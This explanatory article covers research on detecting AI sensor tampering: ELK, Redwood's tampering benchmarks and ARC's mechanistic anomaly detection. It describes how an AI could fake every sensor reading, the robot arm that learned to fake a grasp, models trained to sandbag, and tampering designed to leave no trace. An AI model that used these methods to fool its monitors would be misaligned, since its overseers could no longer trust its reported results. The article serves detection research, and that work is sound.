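# Why sensor tampering may be easier to detect than deception in general

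## The vault, its sensors and the two detection problems

In AI safety research, sensor tampering (or measurement tampering) means that an AI system makes the instruments that track its work report success by means other than succeeding. For example, a coding model might force the unit tests to pass instead of fixing the program. Developers often train AI systems on such readings. When nobody can observe the desired outcome directly, the reward has to come from indirect signals, and a system that learns to corrupt those signals still gets the reward. Researchers at Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have argued that tampering may be easier for people to detect than AI deception in general, because botched tampering tends to leave conflicting readings and successful tampering makes the readings agree through an unusual cause.

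### A diamond, some cameras and a robber

Most of the discussion uses one example, the SmartVault from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from theft. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the machinery, so an AI system works it instead. The core of that system is a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and outputs the footage that should follow. People judge from predicted footage whether the diamond seems safe, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences to find one whose predicted footage the second model scores highly. The part of such a system that chooses the actions is called its policy.

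Nobody in this arrangement checks the diamond itself. Some action sequences stop the robber, while others leave a fake on the pedestal or hack the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the robber has taken the real one. Action sequences with the same predicted footage get the same score. Reading the action sequences does not help either, because many are far too complicated for a person to follow.

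A year later the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* added a different kind of sensor, a pressure plate. In one version of the story, set on a grid, the diamond rests on the plate, which registers the weight of its load, and two cameras pointed at the diamond register the colour of what they see. A robot can push the diamond around, along with rocks of various weights and colours. After 200 time steps a robber wakes up and tries to shove the diamond off the edge of the grid. The robot could use that time to trap the robber. It could also arrange for diamond-coloured objects to end up in front of the cameras and for a rock of the right weight to land on the plate, so that every reading stays good even though the diamond is gone.

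### Why a model may report what people would believe

Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that a hacked camera will show a diamond. The camera's image no longer depends on what is in the room, so the predictor must account for the hack somewhere in its computation to get the forecast right. In that sense it contains information that its overseers lack. Christiano and colleagues use the term eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) for the problem of training a model to report what it internally represents, including events that never show up on camera. There is some evidence that real models contain such knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) collects findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that simple directions in their internal activations carry information about what is true.

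The obvious method is to attach a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for easy cases, where a weak AI ran the vault and anyone can see what happened. They train the reporter on those cases and hope it will also answer truthfully in the hard ones.

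Christiano and colleagues explain why it may not. This training could produce a direct translator, a reporter that converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. Those variables might record what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the point that holds the diamond and gives the matching description. But training could just as well produce a human simulator, a reporter that predicts what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions, and answers accordingly. On the easy cases people conclude the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training scores. Their answers differ only when the camera shows a diamond that is not there, in which case the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".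 If the people who label the easy cases make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it copies them.

Harder training data helps only to a limited extent. A trusted person could run the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then supply the correct labels. This would penalise a reporter that copies the onlookers, but not one that draws the best inferences available to any human. The latter would still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human understands. A preference for simple reporters does not solve the problem either, because imitating a person has a fixed complexity, whereas translating the predictor's knowledge can get more complicated as its model of the world grows.

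Christiano and colleagues consider only questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the goal in much the same way, that a trained agent should accurately report its beliefs both about things its developers can observe and about things they cannot. The problem remains open, and researchers are still building models on which to study it, including Finke and Bhatnagar in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

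### The basic terms, and a vault written in Python

Redwood's researchers turned the story into something one can run experiments on. In Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, each case consists of an input $x$ (the situation and the actions), several yes-or-no measurements $m_1, \dots, m_k$, and a label $y$ for whether the wanted outcome really occurred. A measurement is any recorded signal meant to show whether it did, such as a camera image, a weight or a test result. Tampering makes measurements report a good outcome by some route other than achieving it. Partial tampering corrupts some measurements and not others, so that the readings conflict. After complete tampering every measurement reports a good outcome. For the vault this gives four main cases:

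| Where the diamond is | What the sensors report | Name |
|---|---|---|
| In the vault | All good | Real positive |
| Gone | All good | Fake positive |
| Gone | Some good, some bad | Partial tampering |
| Gone | All bad | An ordinary theft |

When all the readings are good, whether a case is a real or a fake positive depends only on whether the diamond is still in the vault. If it is, the case is a real positive even if someone has rigged a camera. Roger and colleagues speak of measurement tampering only where the measurements are robust enough that they would not all fail together by chance. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* similarly distinguishes "visible" from "covert" tampering, but by whether a human can notice anything wrong.

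In the simplest of Redwood's settings, every case is a short Python program. It creates a vault with a list that initially contains a Diamond object. One block of code then acts as the protector and another as the robber. The sensors are three print statements at the end. They print the highest shine of anything in the vault (a diamond has 5), the highest hardness (also 5) and a text description of the vault, which should contain the word "Diamond". The diamond is safe if and only if a Diamond object is still in the list after both blocks have run.

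In one real positive, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list. The robber removes ("pops") the last item, which is the glass, and the diamond stays where it was. In one fake positive, the protector's code puts a hard rock at the front of the list, overwrites the shine function so that it always returns 5, and overwrites the description function so that it always mentions a diamond. The robber again pops the last item, which is now the diamond. The rock is as hard as a diamond, so the hardness sensor works correctly but measures the wrong object, while the other two functions no longer depend on what is in the vault. Without the line that adds the rock, this would be a case of partial tampering, because the theft would leave the list empty and the hardness reading would fail while shine and description still indicated a diamond.

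Redwood's researchers, not an AI, devised these attacks by writing the building blocks by hand and having a program combine them. A language model serves as the predictor. It reads each program, with the printed results blanked out, and learns to predict what the three sensors will show. The task is to turn this predictor into a detector that separates real positives from fake ones. As with the reporter, careless training may produce a detector that only registers whether all three sensors will indicate a diamond.

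The detector's training data is deliberately limited. The trusted set contains simple cases in which overseers know that no tampering occurred, so every measurement matches the truth. The untrusted set contains harder cases, some with tampering, and overseers cannot tell which. Roger and colleagues suggest that this division could arise in practice if a developer first trains an AI to imitate human demonstrations, which people understand, and then trains it by trial and error for higher reward. After the second stage, the AI's behaviour may become hard to follow.

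Many of the detectors are probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes on its way to an output. It gives each case a score, and the score should be high when the diamond is really there. Roger and colleagues grade detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here has a simple meaning:

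$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(\text{score of a random real positive} > \text{score of a random fake positive}\big)$$

Suppose a probe gives three real positives the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two fake positives the scores 0.6 and 0.2. The real positive scores higher in five of the six real-fake pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector gets 1, and a value well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score fakes higher than real positives. The calculation leaves out cases with bad readings, because a developer who rewards good readings has to worry about the fakes among them, while occasionally giving a low reward to good work that looks bad does less harm.

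### Tampering compared with deception in general

General deception means an AI causing false beliefs by any means and on any subject. Researchers disagree about whether it requires intent. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception without intent, as a statement or action that leads someone to a false belief and to a response, based on that belief, that benefits the system. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, require intent because they are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. A poker player's bluff is strategic in this sense, but a stick insect's camouflage is not, even though it fools predators.

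Tampering that fools the overseers is a form of deception, so any method that caught all deception would also catch this tampering. In that weak sense, detecting tampering cannot be the harder problem. Redwood's researchers go further and propose that tampering has structure of its own, which a detector could exploit without solving deception in general. They describe tampering detection as a subset of ELK with extra conditions: several measurements, outcomes that show up within a short time, and a trusted set alongside an untrusted one.

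The two problems also differ in what a detector has to determine. A tampering detector has to determine whether the diamond is in the vault, and several measurements bear on that. As Christiano and colleagues point out, this is a fact about the outside world, not about what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. Anyone who builds the vault in Python can check whether the diamond is there by looking in the list. A detector for strategic deception needs examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that the field does not have them, because the label depends on what the model believes and wants. For example, if developers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, it may be trying to mislead Alice, but more likely it has just acquired a reflex.

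General deception can also concern things nobody has sensors for. Finke and Bhatnagar train models to withhold solutions in a vulnerability-finding task only when the overseer does not seem to know the answer. The overseer's false belief is about what the model can find, and it is not obvious what would serve as the equivalent of the vault's camera and pressure plate.

### Why one bit of measurement is not enough

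The approach needs at least two bits of measurement. A single sensor that reports only "diamond" or "no diamond" would report "diamond" whether the diamond was safe or tampering had succeeded, and "no diamond" whether there had been an ordinary theft or tampering had failed. Neither reading would reveal that someone had interfered. With $k$ yes-or-no sensors there are $2^k$ possible patterns, of which two are unanimous and $2^k - 2$ contain a conflict. One sensor therefore has no conflicting patterns, two sensors have two, and the Python vault's three sensors have six.

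With a single bit, there is also no agreement between sensors to explain. A chain of events normally leads a camera to report a diamond: the diamond sits on its pedestal, light bounces off it and reaches the lens, and the camera sends a signal. The Alignment Research Center observes that if "the diamond is safe" is defined as whatever normally causes the report, one sensor gives no way to pick out the right event in this chain. A camera and a pressure plate work better together, because their chains of causes meet at the diamond.

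Detecting tampering requires at least two bits, but having two doesn't guarantee it. If both come from the same wire, they will always agree, whoever controls the wire. The bits don't have to come from separate devices, though. Roger and colleagues note that a single video camera can be enough, because the many bits in a video have to fit together. The diamond has to look like a diamond across many pixels and keep its place and shape from one frame to the next. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an example in which a robber puts up a screen playing a film of the undisturbed room in front of the camera. If the screen takes a second, or even half a second, to go up, the video will show it happening. To escape notice, the screen would have to go up entirely between two frames.

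Roger and colleagues think this structure probably makes tampering notably easier to detect than arbitrary hidden knowledge, which may have no particular structure to use. They call this view "quite speculative" and are not confident that reliable detection is possible in all cases.

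## The case that botched tampering leaves conflicting readings

Redwood's first argument compares how honest plans and tampering plans fail. An honest plan for the vault only has to keep the diamond on its pedestal. The camera and the pressure plate will then both give good readings, and if the plan fails, both will give bad ones. A tampering plan has to fool each sensor separately. If it fools the camera but puts a rock of the wrong weight on the plate, the owner sees a diamond on the screen and a weight that does not match it.

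Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI that hacks only one of two cameras, leaving the footage from the two plainly inconsistent. An AI that hacks both could still give itself away if the fake footage looks fake. They hope that any tampering strategy, if carried out badly, would be reasonably likely to leave evidence. Not every failure has to be visible, because an AI in training makes many attempts and a few visible failures could be enough to alert its overseers.

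*Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a small real case in which OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The talk suggests adding a second camera at a different angle, because the arm cannot stand in front of both. The same trick would then produce one picture of a successful grasp and one of an arm holding nothing.

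### Botched tampering by people

In early 2016, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into the air samplers of a monitoring station to lower its pollution readings. The city had 13 state-controlled stations, and those nearby kept reporting normally. InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, summarises the court's findings. Between 7 and 10 p.m. on 5 March, the station's reading for PM10, a measure of airborne particles, fell by 41%, from 361 to 213, while readings at nearby stations rose by 14% on average. The next afternoon, the station's reading jumped by 127% within an hour, while the others barely changed. The national monitoring centre noticed the low figures in an audit and uncovered the fraud.

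Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) describes a second case in another district of the city. The doctored site reported about 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre while other sites in the district reported more than four times as much. Ministry officials noticed the abnormal levels from their headquarters in Beijing.

In both cases the cotton distorted the readings of the sampler that contained it, but readings from other stations exposed the fraud. Detection was slow, however. The officials at the first station tampered 28 times in February and early March, according to Caixin, and their false figures went into the ministry's rankings of 74 cities. Court papers also cover only detected tampering, so nobody can tell from them how often officials got away with it.

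Experiments can fill that gap because the experimenters know which evidence is fake. *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments* (Schneider, Düsel and colleagues, 2022) reviews a series in which students doctored copies of a computer's disk or memory and other people tried to spot the forgeries. When the forgers had to plant false evidence, they mostly failed. Analysts caught all 6 faked browser histories in the first experiment. Students later caught 8 of 10 faked network connections, and teams at a professional conference caught 75 of 91. Visiting a website leaves traces in many places on a disk, and a forger has to make all of them agree.

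Removing evidence was harder to detect. Students caught 20 of 31 such forgeries in one experiment and 19 of 21 in a repeat, but professional teams caught only 34 of 54 and mistook 17 of 47 untouched disks for forgeries. Making a camera show a diamond that isn't there resembles planting evidence, while silencing an alarm resembles removing it, so the argument is probably stronger for sensors that must report something specific when all is well. The forgers were students working on an unfamiliar task, so a capable AI may do better.

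### How often a fake comes out incomplete

An invented example, which does not come from any of these papers, shows how much depends on the way the fakes fail. Suppose a tamperer has to fake $k$ sensors and succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. The fake is complete with probability $p^k$, and every sensor shows the theft with probability $(1-p)^k$. In the remaining cases the readings conflict:

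$$P(\text{conflict}) = 1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

The table uses $p = 0.9$. In its last row, 90% of attempts go through a single route, such as the software that collects the readings, that corrupts either all ten sensors or none. That route also works 90% of the time. The other 10% of attempts fake the sensors one by one.

| Set-up | Complete fake | Conflict | All readings bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sensors, faked independently | 72.9% | 27.0% | 0.1% |
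| 10 sensors, faked independently | 34.9% | 65.1% | Almost 0% |
| 10 sensors, mostly faked through one route | 84.5% | 6.5% | 9.0% |

When the fakes are independent, going from three sensors to ten makes most attempts fail visibly, with nearly two conflicts for every complete fake. With the same number of sensors but the shared route, there is only one conflict for every 13 complete fakes. Skill also reduces conflicts. A tamperer who succeeds 99% of the time at each of ten independent sensors leaves a conflict in only 9.6% of attempts. Control theory has theorems on how many sensors an attacker must corrupt to stay hidden, but the number of sensors matters less if one weakness lets an attacker corrupt them all.

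Honest plans can produce conflicts too, because sensors break. Suppose each of three sensors gives a wrong reading 1% of the time. About 3% of honest plans will then end in a conflict. If 10 plans in 1,000 involve tampering, the overseers can expect about 3 conflicts from tampering and 29 from faulty sensors. This is why Redwood's definition requires measurements that rarely fail by chance.

The argument also requires the sensors to measure the same fact. Another of Redwood's datasets consists of short programs, with test cases as the measurements. In one example, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first one. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A third test, 1 + 2, would fail and create a conflict, but only because of an ordinary bug, since each test checks a different part of the function's behaviour. In the untrusted part of this dataset, 45% of cases are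 wrong programs that pass some of their tests, and Roger and colleagues accept that a conflict there is not strong evidence of tampering. This seriously limits the argument, because unit tests are a common training signal for coding models.

A third dataset fits this case better. In its stories, written by GPT-4, an AI has to earn a certain sum and may try to deceive an auditor instead. The auditor looks at the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. All three checks concern the same money, and innocent actions rarely make them disagree.

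### From visible failures to complete fakes

Conflicting readings reveal only the tampering attempt that produced them. To catch an attempt that succeeds, Roger and colleagues propose using the conflicting cases as labelled examples of tampering. Overseers can pick out these cases automatically, without understanding what the AI did. They then train a detector on the predictor's internal activations to separate the conflicting cases from the trusted set, and apply it to the cases in which every reading is good, where they cannot otherwise tell which are fake.

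The Python vault shows why this might work. The fake positive described earlier and its partial version differ only in the line that adds the rock. The predictor has to follow the overwritten shine and description functions in both to forecast correctly. A detector that learns from the partial case to recognise overwritten functions would also flag the complete one. Recognising theft alone would not be enough to succeed in training, because half of the vault's trusted programs are ordinary thefts.

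The detector could, however, get a perfect training score by predicting whether the readings will disagree, because they disagree in every conflicting case and in no trusted case. They also agree in every complete fake, so a detector that relied on disagreement would pass them all as clean. The labels do not rule this out, and whether trained probes avoid it has to be tested by experiment.

The method also needs enough conflicts to learn from. Redwood's researchers chose to include conflicting readings in 15% of programs in the vault's untrusted training data, and fake positives in 10%. An AI that developers reward for good readings has a reason to avoid conflicts, so real data might contain far fewer. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could produce some by hand, since they can probably fool one sensor even when they can't fool all of them.

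The Alignment Research Center had earlier examined a related idea, that the actions involved in covert tampering may resemble those involved in visible tampering. A tamperer who takes over a camera has to specify what it should show. With a slightly different specification, almost the same actions would make the camera show something physically impossible. A person who saw the impossible footage would know that the original actions were suspect too, even without understanding how either set of actions worked.

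An older proposal is to look for the visible failure just before the tampering is complete. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor et al. (2016) describe an AI tasked with putting a sandwich in a room, watched by a camera, a scale and a person with a button. They doubt that ever more elaborate sensors would keep working against highly capable systems. In their hardest case, the AI unplugs its camera and scale and connects itself to a simulated world (a "delusion box"), where all its future observations match those of a room with a sandwich. Just before that, the AI could still look at the real table and see that it was empty.

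To use this, they describe each state of the world by a point $\varphi(S)$ in a space with few dimensions, chosen so that the point helps to predict future observations. Let $A$ be the state with a real sandwich, $C$ the state inside the delusion box and $C_{t-1}$ the state just before it. The triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert \varphi(C) - \varphi(A) \rVert \;\ge\; \lVert \varphi(C_{t-1}) - \varphi(A) \rVert - \lVert \varphi(C_{t-1}) - \varphi(C) \rVert$$

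The first term on the right should be large, because looking at the table would give different results in $C_{t-1}$ and $A$. If developers also require $\varphi$ to change slowly from one moment to the next, the second term is small. The delusion box is then far from the real sandwich, and an AI rewarded for getting close to $A$ gains little by entering it. Taylor et al. call the idea worth exploring but do not do the formal work. The idea depends on the state before the last step looking different from success.

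### What the predictor has to represent

When a tampering plan succeeds, its overseers see only good readings. They cannot inspect the causes in the world to find out how close the plan came to producing conflicting ones. Roger and colleagues therefore need the predictor to internally treat a visible failure as a real possibility whenever an action attempts tampering, even if the attempt succeeds.

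Some more invented numbers show what this could look like. Suppose a predictor gives each of three sensors a 97% chance of a good reading. Under an honest plan the sensors stand or fall together, so the chance that all three are good is also 97%. Under a tampering plan whose parts can fail independently, it is $0.97^3$, or about 91%. The difference is the probability that one particular sensor reads good while at least one other reads bad:

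$$P(m_i = 1) - P(\text{all } m = 1) = P(m_i = 1 \text{ and some other } m_j = 0)$$

Redwood's predictors estimate both quantities on the left. If a predictor were well calibrated and uncertain whether the tampering would work, its forecasts would show the difference.

A better predictor would be less uncertain about whether an attack works. In the Python vault, the program's text determines this, so a perfect predictor would predict good readings with certainty for every complete fake. Redwood's predictor came fairly close, with an AUROC of 0.97 for telling good readings of individual sensors from bad ones. As predictors approach perfection, any sign of an attempt has to come from their internal computation, such as a step they carry out for both failed and successful attempts. Predictors would probably stay uncertain for longer in a setting messier than a short program.

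Roger and colleagues want it to be "plausible", in a particular sense, that a tampering action would leave evidence, but they do not know how to make that sense precise or whether it is fully coherent. One difficulty is defining a worse execution of the same plan. Changing one line of a vault program that fakes every sensor reading may make the readings conflict, but changing several lines of an honest program can do the same. The argument therefore needs a measure of distance between plans that puts tampering plans, but not honest ones, close to visible failures.

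### Tampering that fails without a trace

Some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. In an extreme case constructed by the Alignment Research Center, an AI computes a hash of its next 50,000 actions, a short code that would come out differently if any of those actions changed. It then installs a device that cuts power to its own motors unless its actions match the code. Changing an action would normally produce visible tampering, but here the device shuts the AI down and no tampering happens, so every plan that differs slightly from the original looks harmless.

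A more natural version needs no such device. In a chaotic environment, a small change at step 17 can alter what is possible at step 140, so the AI has to prepare early for exactly the tampering it intends. The visible and covert plans may then be similar in a way that is meaningful to the AI but involve quite different actions. If developers select against every plan that resembles visible tampering, these brittle plans may be the ones that remain. The Alignment Research Center presents these cases as possible but does not estimate their likelihood. The shared route in the table above is a more ordinary example. When it fails, it corrupts none of the ten sensors, and the result looks like a simple theft.

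### Tampering by someone else

The argument so far has assumed that only the AI might tamper with the sensors. In the Alignment Research Center's versions of the vault, the robber may tamper with them too. This creates a problem for the argument when the AI guards the sensors against the robber, because if it guards them badly, the robber may corrupt some and miss others.

| Plan | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
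|---|---|---|
| Keep the diamond safe when nobody is attacking the sensors | All readings good | All readings bad |
| Tamper with the sensors | All readings good | Readings conflict |
| Guard the diamond and its sensors against a robber who attacks both | All readings good | Readings conflict |

The last two plans produce the same readings in both columns. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot distinguish them, since either could plausibly produce evidence of tampering. A developer who penalised every plan that might have led to conflicting readings would discourage the AI from defending its sensors. Roger and colleagues think outside tampering is not relevant in most scenarios. That may be true for a model working alone in a closed test environment, but vaults and much of computer security exist to protect against outsiders.

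Outsiders can also make a success look like a failure. In some of the GPT-4 stories, another party interferes with the audit so that the AI seems to have missed its target. If that party fools only one of the three checks, the readings conflict even though the money is in the bank. A conflict is evidence that someone interfered, but it doesn't show who did or whether the desired outcome occurred.

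## The case that faked agreement has a different cause

Complete tampering leaves no conflict between the readings, so a detector has only readings that look good to work with. In November 2022, Paul Christiano published the Alignment Research Center's argument that these readings look good for a different reason than normal ones do. Two cameras normally show the same diamond because light reflects off one stable object into both lenses. If the diamond is stolen and both camera feeds are faked, they show the same diamond because someone designed the two pictures to match. A predictor that forecasts both situations correctly probably reaches the same forecast by different internal steps. The hope is to detect the unfamiliar steps even when nobody can see anything wrong with the forecast.

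So many pixels would almost never agree across cameras and frames by chance, so their agreement must have another cause. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that honest readings agree because they reflect a coherent world, and faked ones because their maker wanted them to look coherent.

The same contrast can arise in the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that update together by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern of live cells that crosses the grid diagonally, moving one cell every four steps. The Alignment Research Center imagines a grid of 100 by 100 cells with sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75). A glider that sets off one sensor reaches the other 200 steps later, and in the training data this is the only reason the sensors fire 200 steps apart. An agent that can insert gliders at the edge of the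 grid could instead send two, timed to produce the same readings without either glider travelling between the sensors.

### Why a perfect replica still counts

Suppose the robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, so every frame still appears to show the diamond. Normally the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change. That step of the explanation is false here, because the arrangement did change. The image stayed the same because the robber had studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way.

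Even if the replica matches the diamond atom for atom, so that the arrangement is the same after the swap as before it, the normal explanation still fails, because it includes a reason why the arrangement lasts. The atoms sit in a potential well, a low-energy state that small disturbances can't knock them out of. The swap was an enormous disturbance, and the arrangement stayed the same only because someone chose a matching replacement. No examination of the object on the pedestal could reveal this, because the only difference is in how the object got there.

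Christiano thinks it may be impossible to steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason. If an action did preserve every step of the normal explanation, he would be content to define that action as "not stealing the diamond".

### Turning the argument into a test

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the method built on this argument, flags cases where a model gives a familiar output through an unfamiliar internal mechanism. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method can ignore a strange input if the model processes it in the usual way and flag an ordinary-looking one if the model doesn't.

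The test needs an explanation of how the predictor's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and inputs produce its forecast. This explanation would trace how internal quantities vary together and how they lead to a forecast of a diamond on every camera. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes this kind of explanation as mathematical rather than written in natural language. No person has to be able to read it. It is also true that the predictor forecasts a steady diamond because developers trained it to match reality, where diamonds stay where they are, but that only describes where the predictor came from and gives no way to examine a single forecast.

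The basic version has three steps:

1. On a set of cases without tampering, find an explanation $\pi$ of why the predictor so often forecasts good readings.
2. Given a new plan with a good forecast, work out how much of that forecast $\pi$ accounts for.
3. If $\pi$ accounts for little of it, treat the plan as possible tampering.

This version has a gap, because the predictor may have given tampering a small probability in the training cases even if none occurred. The best explanation of its forecasts would then include tampering as one mechanism among many, so a fake would count as explained. Overseers can't delete that mechanism because they don't know which one it is.

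Christiano's answer is a conservative version of the test. Suppose that a good forecast can come about in $N$ separate ways, and that way $k$ has probability $p_k$ on the training set. The overseers choose a small number $\varepsilon$ that they are confident exceeds the share of good forecasts due to tampering. A set $S$ of ways is then "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the effect:

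$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

The score of a new case is the smallest fraction of its good forecast that any plausibly good set accounts for. Overseers don't know which of these sets contains exactly the honest ways, but they know that one of them does. If a new case's good forecast comes entirely from tampering, the honest set accounts for none of it, so the score is zero.

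Suppose that among the training cases with good forecasts, nobody tries to steal the diamond in 70%, a lock stops the robber in 29.9%, and someone fakes the sensors in 0.1%. The table gives the score of a new case with each of these causes, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a fail.

| $\varepsilon$ | Nobody tries | The lock stops the robber | Someone fakes the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
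| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 35% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When $\varepsilon$ is 0.05%, only the full set of three causes covers enough of the training data, so the fake passes. At 1%, the set without the fake also qualifies, so the fake fails. At 35%, even "nobody tries" qualifies by itself, so the test flags an ordinary lock. $\varepsilon$ must therefore be larger than the share due to tampering and smaller than the share of any honest cause the overseers want to allow.

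There may be no such value of $\varepsilon$ if there are very many honest causes. Christiano imagines a billion equally common reasons for a diamond to stay in place, with $\varepsilon$ at one in a billion. The test then can't distinguish any one of them from tampering. Overseers could lower $\varepsilon$ by preparing cleaner data, or ask the AI for a range of plans whose causes are about as common as they were in training. Christiano considers these false alarms mild and manageable.

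Real explanations will not be neat sums of separate causes, so in general the test would run over sub-explanations of $\pi$, each of which keeps some mechanisms and ignores others. Ignoring a mechanism should be like removing a term from a sum, which affects every case where the mechanism played a part. If a sub-explanation could drop individual cases instead, there would always be one that covers the training data and omits just the new case, and the test would flag everything.

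### Could the normal explanation cover a fake?

In comments on the Alignment Research Center's proposal, Ramana Kumar pointed out that an explanation of the predictor's internals need not match anything a person would recognise. A group of circuits might look like an internal rule that objects persist, but act like one only on the training data. On some new input, the same circuits might still forecast that the diamond stays in place after the real one has gone. The explanation would then cover both the honest cases and the fake one.

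Christiano replied that such explanations do no harm as long as another one covers the training data but not the fake, because the test uses the lowest score. Suppose the predictor computes whether anyone has hacked the camera, and the answer in training is always no. A sub-explanation can replace that computation with a fixed "no" and still account for all the training forecasts. It will fail on the first case where the answer is yes and the forecast depends on it. Christiano could not find a concrete example that defeats this reply and tentatively thought none exists, but said the question would stay open until someone had a satisfactory definition of explanation.

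Kumar also called the approach unfalsifiable. If the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone, the usual explanation of its forecast seems, almost by definition, not to apply, so no counterexample could exist. Christiano disagreed, because the claim can be stated without the word "know". It would be false if training could produce a model that follows a complex plan to tamper with its sensors, but no explanation distinguished this from the normal case. If someone builds the method, people could also test whether it catches actual tampering. Complexity theory and experiments both bear on whether different causes can always be separated.

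### Two sensors and their covariance

With a camera and a pressure plate, the agreement itself becomes something to explain. Let $D = 1$ if the diamond is safe and 0 if not, and let $C$ and $W$ be 1 when the camera and the plate give good readings. Suppose the diamond is safe in 90% of training cases and both sensors follow it exactly. Their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is

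$$\text{Cov}(C, W) = P(C = 1 \text{ and } W = 1) - P(C = 1)\,P(W = 1) = 0.9 - 0.81 = 0.09$$

Two unrelated sensors that each gave a good reading 90% of the time would both do so in 81% of cases. These two do so in 90%, and the covariance is the difference. A standard identity divides it into a part that comes from the diamond and a part that doesn't:

$$\text{Cov}(C, W) = \underbrace{\text{Cov}\big(E[C \mid D],\, E[W \mid D]\big)}_{\text{through the diamond}} + \underbrace{E\big[\text{Cov}(C, W \mid D)\big]}_{\text{by any other route}}$$

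Once $D$ is fixed, neither sensor varies, so the part of the covariance from other routes is zero. The whole 0.09 comes from the variance of $D$, which is $0.9 \times 0.1$. If each sensor independently misreads 1% of the time, the covariance falls to about 0.086, but all of it still comes from the variance of $D$.

Now suppose that in every plan in a batch, the robber gets the diamond and a piece of malware tries to fake both sensors. The malware succeeds 90% of the time, and both sensors show the theft the other 10%.

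| | Training cases | Malware cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both readings good | 90% | 90% |
| Both readings bad | 10% | 10% |
| Covariance | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Part through the diamond | 0.09 | 0 |
| Part by another route | 0 | 0.09 |

No statistic of the readings can distinguish the two columns. The diamond is gone in every malware case, so $D$ never varies and can't explain any of the agreement. Overseers can't do this calculation on the untrusted set because they don't know $D$ there. They would need an outcome variable inside the predictor, one that represents whether the diamond is safe and that the predictor uses to forecast both sensors.

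### The latest common cause

A covariance describes many cases, but a detector has to judge one plan at a time. It should also accept new ways of protecting the diamond, which the simpler test might flag if nothing like them occurred in training. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes a stricter condition on the sub-explanations. Each one must account for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the agreement between the sensors on the training set. On the new case, it must also account for the camera's reading and the plate's reading separately. Among the sub-explanations that meet both requirements, the test picks the one that accounts for the least agreement on the new case.

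When a plan fakes both readings, the sub-explanation can include a link from tampering to the camera's reading and another from tampering to the plate's. It can leave out the link from variation in tampering to the covariance of the sensors, because the sensors' agreement in training came almost entirely from the diamond. The sub-explanation then accounts for each reading separately but not for their agreement, so the test flags the plan.

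By contrast, a plan that uses a clever new defence passes. To account for the training data, a sub-explanation must include the link from variation in the diamond's safety to the covariance. To account for either reading on the new case, it must also include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, since both readings came about that way. A sub-explanation with both links also accounts for the agreement between the readings, whatever else it is permitted to omit.

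The test picks out the latest common cause of the camera's and the plate's readings, which is the diamond's safety. The two readings also share earlier causes, such as a sturdy lock or a robber who stayed at home. The lock and the clever defence both affect the readings by keeping the diamond safe, while tampering affects each sensor without acting through the diamond's safety.

The distinction matters for tasks meant to do something new. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's proposal asked how anyone could test whether a new drug had cured a cancer "for the normal reason" if no drug had cured it before. Christiano answered that the drug can restore the patient's health in a new way, as long as the patient then appears healthy on camera for the normal reason, through a familiar path from the patient's health to the camera.

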